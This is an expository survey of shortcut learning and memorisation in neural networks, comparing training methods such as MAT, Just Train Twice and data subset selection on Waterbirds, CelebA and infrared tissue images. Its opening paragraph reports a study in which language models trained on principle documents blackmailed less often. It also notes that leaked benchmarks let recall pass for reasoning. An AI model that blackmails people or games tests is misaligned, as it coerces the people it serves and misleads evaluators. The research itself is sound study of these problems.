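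In a related experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the principles and looked for memorisation. Models that recalled the principles better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less often. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had partly absorbed the principles instead of just memorising the text. But the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have improved recall and behaviour separately.

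### Where the comparison with image classifiers fails

In language models, as in image classifiers, fitting the training examples does not determine what a network does elsewhere. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on documents that described different values, then fine-tuned them identically. The models adopted different values. What a network learned earlier affects which rule it learns from the same examples, just as pretraining on ImageNet made it easier for image classifiers to use the birds in Waterbirds.

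The account of memorised exceptions applies less well to language models. A photograph in Waterbirds has one label, and its background either matches that label or doesn't. For a passage of text, a language model makes hundreds of predictions, many of which have several reasonable answers. It can use grammar for one token, a stored phrase for the next and a misleading association for a third, so the passage belongs to neither a majority nor a minority group. Without fixed groups, researchers cannot measure worst-group accuracy. They can define both labels and groups by choosing a classification task, as they did with negation words in MultiNLI, but only for shortcuts they already suspect.

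The lost-pressure argument also holds only if the network trains on the exceptions often enough to memorise them. This is plausible in fine-tuning, but much less so for pretraining text that appears once. A language model could still learn a shortcut from such text, because learning one does not require memorisation, as the proof for the XOR task showed.

Leaked benchmarks also differ from Waterbirds in how memorisation relates to the shortcut. In Waterbirds, the network memorises the training images on which its shortcut fails, and new images expose the failure. With a leaked question, memorisation is itself the shortcut, because the model recalls the answer instead of solving the problem. The test cannot expose this because it repeats a question from the training data.

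## How the problem is detected and what training methods achieve

To detect that a network relies on a shortcut, a test must include examples on which the shortcut fails and score them separately. The table uses invented accuracies to compare three networks on data in which the majority makes up 95% of both the training and test sets.

| What the network does | Majority, training | Majority, test | Minority, training | Minority, test | Average, test |
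|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the shortcut only | 99% | 99% | 5% | 5% | 94.3% |
| Uses the shortcut and memorises the exceptions | 100% | 99% | 100% | 5% | 94.3% |
| Uses the relevant feature and memorises a few hard examples | 100% | 95% | 100% | 95% | 95.0% |

The last two networks have the same training accuracy, and all three have almost the same average test accuracy. Test accuracy on the minority shows that the first two rely on the shortcut. These two differ in the gap between training and test accuracy on the minority, which is 95 points for the network that memorises the exceptions and zero for the one that gets them wrong. A large gap alone does not prove that there is a shortcut, because a group made up of rare subtypes would also have a large gap.

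These comparisons need group labels, so somebody has to suspect the shortcut first. Researchers can avoid the need for group labels by using held-out predictions for the training examples. They train one network on each half of the training set, then have each network classify the half it has not seen. If only the network trained on an image classifies it correctly, that network has probably memorised it. Two networks give only a rough, yes-or-no version of the leave-one-out score, and the held-out errors include mislabelled and unusual images as well as exceptions to a shortcut. Someone still has to find out what the errors have in common, for instance that most of the misclassified landbirds are on water.

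Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy, a tool that partly automates this search. For each image, SpRAy makes a heatmap of the pixels that contributed to the network's output, then groups similar heatmaps. When half of the zeros in a set of handwritten digits were red, the heatmaps for zeros formed two clusters, one for colour and one for shape. SpRAy worked less well with more complex features and with very small minority groups.

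### Infrared images of prostate tissue

Oh and colleagues used several of these measurements on a real medical task. They photographed prostate tissue from 14 patients in infrared, with ten wavelength bands, and in ordinary colour after staining. They cut the images into 9,639 patches and trained a ResNet-50 from scratch to detect tumours, repeating this for 15 random splits of the patients.

| Training images | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
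|---|---|---|---|
| Stained tissue | 90.1% | 83.9% | 6.2 points |
| Infrared | 87.6% | 76.4% | 11.2 points |
| Infrared, each patch averaged to one colour | 82.6% | 76.0% | 6.6 points |

A separate network could convert the infrared images into realistic stained ones, and a classifier trained on the converted images reached 83.2% accuracy. The infrared images therefore contained enough information, but the original network did not use it. Averaging each patch, which removed all its shapes and textures, lowered training accuracy by 5 points but test accuracy by only 0.4 points.

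The extra training accuracy could have come from memorising patches or from learning quirks that many patches share. To distinguish these, Oh and colleagues removed the hardest 5% of the training patches, retrained the network, and measured how much worse it did on the removed patches. They ranked difficulty by a combination of measures, including how late the network learned a patch and how often it forgot it. The stained-tissue networks scored 4.9 points higher than the infrared ones on this test of memorisation. Removing the hard patches also raised the infrared networks' test accuracy by 2.4 points. Oh and colleagues conclude that the infrared networks relied more on misleading patterns shared by many patches.

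So the networks with the larger gap memorised less. The gap equals average memorisation only when training and test examples come from the same distribution, and here the test patients were new. If some patches from the training patients were also held back, the drop in accuracy on those patches would reflect memorisation, and any further drop on new patients would reflect features specific to the training patients.

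The memorisation estimate is rough. The researchers removed all the hard patches at once, so for each patch, the network also lost similar patches from which it might have learned the label. They trained the networks for only about ten passes through the data, and the networks still misclassified many hard patches in training. The labels also came from the stained images, which may have favoured networks trained on those images.

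The result nevertheless weakens the claim that a shortcut does harm only when combined with memorisation. It fits gradient starvation better, because average infrared colour already classified most patches correctly, which left little loss to drive the learning of shapes. Oh and colleagues also trained separate networks on single infrared bands and found that the more informative a band's average intensity was, the less the network used fine spatial detail.

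### Shifting the loss with held-out predictions

Memorisation-aware training (MAT), the method of Bayat and colleagues, uses held-out predictions to change the loss. Let f(x) be the network's outputs for an image, one number per class, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. MAT minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\Big(\text{softmax}\big(f(x_i) + \log \bar p(\cdot \mid x_i)\big),\ y_i\Big), \qquad \bar p(y \mid x) = \sum_{\hat y} p(y \mid \hat y)\, p(\hat y \mid x)$$

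Here p(ŷ | x) is the prediction of a network that was not trained on the image, and p(y | ŷ) is how often the true label is y when that network predicts ŷ. The held-out predictions come from an earlier method, XRM, which trains two networks on random halves of the data and flips some labels to make the networks rely even more on the shortcut. After training, MAT uses f alone, so f has to learn what the held-out predictions do not capture.

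Suppose the held-out network classifies by background, which gives the right label for 900 of 1,000 photographs of cows and camels. The adjusted prediction gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 for a cow on grass and 0.1 for a cow on sand. The shift is therefore ln 9, or about 2.2, in favour of the right label for the 900 photographs and against it for the other 100. The table shows what happens at the start of training, when f has a margin of zero on every image.

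| | Loss, ERM | Loss, MAT | Contribution to the update, ERM | Contribution to the update, MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each majority example | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Each minority example | 0.69 | 2.30 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Under ERM, the 900 majority examples contribute 450 in total and the 100 minority examples contribute 50, so the net pull towards the shortcut is 400. Under MAT, each group contributes 90, so the net pull towards the shortcut is zero and the pull towards the relevant feature is 180. MAT therefore removes the early lead that the lost-pressure argument depends on.

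MAT does not stop the network from memorising the exceptions later, since this only takes a margin 2.2 higher. Its shift stays the same throughout training, so at large margins it acts like a fixed weight, here 9 for the minority and 1/9 for the majority, whose effect fades when the data are separable. If the minimum-norm argument is right, MAT should need early stopping or another limit on fitting, as reweighting does. Bayat and colleagues did stop training early.

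The table gives worst-group accuracy. In the rows marked "validation", researchers used group labels only to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Without group labels, they chose MAT's settings using groups inferred from mistakes on held-out data.

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Validation | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
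| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 64.3% |
| Automatic feature reweighting | Validation | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 68.7% |
| Logit correction | Validation | 90.5% | 88.1% | – | 70.3% |
| MAT | Validation | 88.1% | 90.5% | 74.6% | 74.0% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 86.5% | 88.3% | 73.4% | 73.8% |
| ERM | None | 66.4% | 54.3% | 67.9% | 67.2% |
| XRM, then group DRO | None | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 72.2% |
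| MAT | None | 88.1% | 89.9% | 73.0% | 68.1% |

MAT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 90.5% on CelebA. Logit correction and automatic feature reweighting did better on Waterbirds. Logit correction uses a deliberately biased second network to shift the outputs in a similar way to MAT, and automatic feature reweighting retrains the last layer with more weight on badly predicted examples. Bayat and colleagues ran ERM, group DRO and MAT themselves but took the other figures from the original papers, so small differences mean little.

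Without group labels, MAT kept its gains on three datasets, but on CivilComments it was only 0.9 points ahead of ERM. Group DRO with groups inferred from the same held-out mistakes did about as well as MAT on Waterbirds and CelebA, and better on CivilComments. MAT's benefit therefore probably comes more from identifying the exceptions than from how it changes the loss.

### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice finds the exceptions more simply, by training a network with ERM and listing the training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a new network from scratch with extra weight on those examples. This assumes that the first network has learned the shortcut but has not yet memorised the exceptions. If it has fitted the whole training set, the list is empty. The method also assumes that most of the listed examples are exceptions, because it gives mislabelled examples extra weight too. The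 second network can still memorise the listed examples, which would cancel the effect of the weights. These assumptions seem to hold fairly well for Waterbirds and CelebA but not for CivilComments, where the method did worse than ERM.

### Keeping a tenth of the data

Fazla and Hashemi also look for the exceptions, but they change the training set and leave the loss alone. Their method first trains a network for a tenth of the usual number of passes. After each pass, it gives every example a weight of

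$$\exp\left(-\frac{\text{loss}}{\text{median loss}}\right)$$

An example with a third of the median loss gets a weight of 0.72 and one with three times the median gets 0.05, so the first network learns mainly from examples with low loss, which usually leads it to learn the shortcut. The method then trains a second network, adding the first network's log-probabilities to the second network's outputs, much as in MAT. It relies on the weights and short training, rather than MAT's held-out predictions, to keep the first network from memorising exceptions.

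Each image gets two scores, one from each network, equal to its average loss during that network's training. The first measures how difficult the shortcut is, and the second how difficult the relevant feature is. For the 100 Waterbirds images with the hardest birds, the second set of scores closely matched scores from a network trained on birds without backgrounds (cosine similarity 0.92). The method first keeps images with a high shortcut score, since these are probably exceptions to the shortcut. It fills the remaining places with majority images, which in small subsets usually cover the whole range of bird difficulty. It then trains a network on this subset in the ordinary way, weighting classes equally.

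The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The third column is for a method that uses true group labels to keep as many exceptions as possible, then adds majority images at random.

| Share of data kept | Fazla and Hashemi's selection | Exceptions, then random majority images | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.9% | 92.7% | 62.2% |
| 20% | 90.6% | 87.5% | 73.4% |
| 40% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 75.5% |
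| 60% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 78.0% |
| 80% | 83.7% | 81.5% | 79.4% |

With all the data, the figure was 81.2%. This is higher than Bayat and colleagues' ERM figure, so the two papers' gains are not directly comparable.

Balance explains most of this pattern. A 10% subset has 479 images, of which the 240 exceptions can make up half. In a 60% subset, they can make up only 8%. Fazla and Hashemi also kept the number of updates constant, so the network passed through the smallest subset 3,000 times. It had ample opportunity to memorise those images and still did well on new ones. This supports the view that memorisation does little harm once the shortcut no longer predicts the label. But like the success of subsampling, this result does not show which of the two arguments is right.

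The relevant-feature scores may matter more on coloured digits, where the method reached 83.4% at 10%, compared with 71.7% using random majority images. However, the 71.7% figure varied greatly between runs.

The method needs no group labels, but it requires choosing how much data to keep. The best share depends on the number of exceptions, which is unknown without those labels. On MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs and the shortcut is whether the animal is indoors, worst-group accuracy was 76.9% with 20% of the data and 82.6% with 40%.

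### When selecting data goes wrong

Most methods for selecting training data aim to preserve average accuracy. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, studied what such methods do to shortcuts, using five difficulty scores on ten datasets. They measured a dataset's bias by

$$\max_{y,a} \frac{P(a \mid y)}{P(a)}$$

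where y is a label and a is a value of the shortcut. In Waterbirds, 95% of waterbirds but only 26% of all birds are on water, which gives a bias of about 3.7. A value of 1 means that the shortcut and the label are unrelated.

Scores based on how a network learns, such as EL2N, often identified the exceptions. Scores based on an image's position in a pretrained network's representation usually did not, except on simple datasets. On UrbanCars with objects as the shortcut, one such score found exceptions with an average precision of 5.2%, compared with 5.0% for random guessing. Selecting training images with these representation-based scores is therefore less likely to increase the bias by accident. By contrast, keeping the images that EL2N rates easiest removes the exceptions. In Fazla and Hashemi's experiments, training on the easiest 10% gave a worst-group accuracy of 39.9% on Waterbirds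 and zero on coloured digits.

Keeping the hardest examples can lower the bias, but Dharmasiri and colleagues found that a less biased subset does not reliably produce a network that performs well on every group. In Fazla and Hashemi's results, the hardest 10% by EL2N gave 88.1% on Waterbirds but only 28.5% on UrbanCars with backgrounds as the shortcut, compared with 51.1% for a random 10% of UrbanCars. One likely reason is that some hard examples are ambiguous, so a network learns little about the relevant feature from them. As with the balanced parity task, weakening the shortcut is not enough if the network cannot learn the right rule from the remaining data.

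Dharmasiri and colleagues found that networks trained on small random subsets of Waterbirds kept a high average accuracy while their worst-group accuracy fell substantially. In Fazla and Hashemi's version of this test, training on a random 10% of the data lowered average accuracy by 1.3 points and worst-group accuracy by 19 points.

### Retraining the last layer when exceptions are scarce

Last-layer retraining assumes that the earlier layers already represent the relevant feature. It also requires a balanced set of group-labelled examples, preferably held out from training. Delzer and Bender point out that the smallest group limits the size of this set. If one of four groups has only ten examples, the balanced set has 40, and ten images may not represent their group. A network can therefore contain the right information and still be hard to correct, because there are too few exceptions to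 retrain the last layer well.

### Who supplies the labels and chooses the model

The methods differ in what they need to know about the groups.

| Method | Group labels for training | Other requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | All training examples | Group labels to choose settings |
| Last-layer retraining | A small balanced set | Relevant feature already represented |
| Just Train Twice | None | Group labels to choose settings |
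| MAT | None | True or inferred groups to choose settings |
| Fazla and Hashemi's selection | None | A suitable share of data to keep |

Choosing settings by ordinary validation accuracy can undo the benefit of all these methods. On Waterbirds, ERM had an average accuracy of 97.3% and MAT 90.4%, so anyone comparing averages would choose ERM. Average accuracy also favours ERM on CelebA and MultiNLI. Bombari and Mondelli derived a similar trade-off for regression.

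Worst-group validation accuracy avoids this problem only if the validation set contains enough exceptions. With ten exceptions and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 13 percentage points. Bayat and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings for each method. With so few exceptions, chance would often determine which of the 16 scored highest.

Delzer and Bender tested methods under such conditions, with little data and a shortcut that was almost as reliable in the validation set as in training. They found that having too few minority examples made the choice of models and settings unreliable. They ran each method that needs group labels twice, once with true labels and once with labels from SpRAy, and concluded that the need for labels limits the practical use of many methods. Their comparison included group DRO and last-layer retraining, but not MAT or Just Train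 Twice. They applied group DRO to a network that had already learned the shortcut, which may have put group DRO at a disadvantage.

The most consistent method in their tests was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender had helped to develop. It alters an image slightly until the network changes its answer, then asks a teacher whether the right answer has also changed. The teacher can be a person or, in experiments, an unbiased network. For example, if the task is to recognise smiles and a bold watermark usually accompanies them, the altered image may have a bolder watermark but the same mouth. The method then adds that image to the training set with its original label. This creates new exceptions to the link between watermarks and smiles, so the method can work even when the original data contain none. It needs no group labels, but the teacher must already know the right answers.

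### Which gains survive on the infrared images

Oh and colleagues tried many general-purpose methods on their infrared images, on which ordinary training had scored 76.4%. Just Train Twice gained 4.0 points, more than any other method that did not use stained-tissue images. Randomly changing the colours gained 3.3 points. With only 14 patients, the confidence intervals extended 5 points or more in each direction, so even the 4.0-point gain is uncertain.

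A dropout method designed to confine memorised details to particular units, like the one Nanfack and Belilovsky used on CelebA, gained 2.4 points. Memorisation seems to have been a smaller part of the problem here, so limiting it helped less. Methods that suppress the shortcut make the network lose useful information, because average infrared colour does help to identify tumours.

The largest gains came from the converted images, which raised test accuracy to 84.7% when combined with the original infrared images. The conversion changes how easily a classifier can extract the shapes and textures, a property that Hermann and colleagues call availability. It cannot add information about a particular piece of tissue, although the network that performs it has learned from pairs of infrared and stained images.
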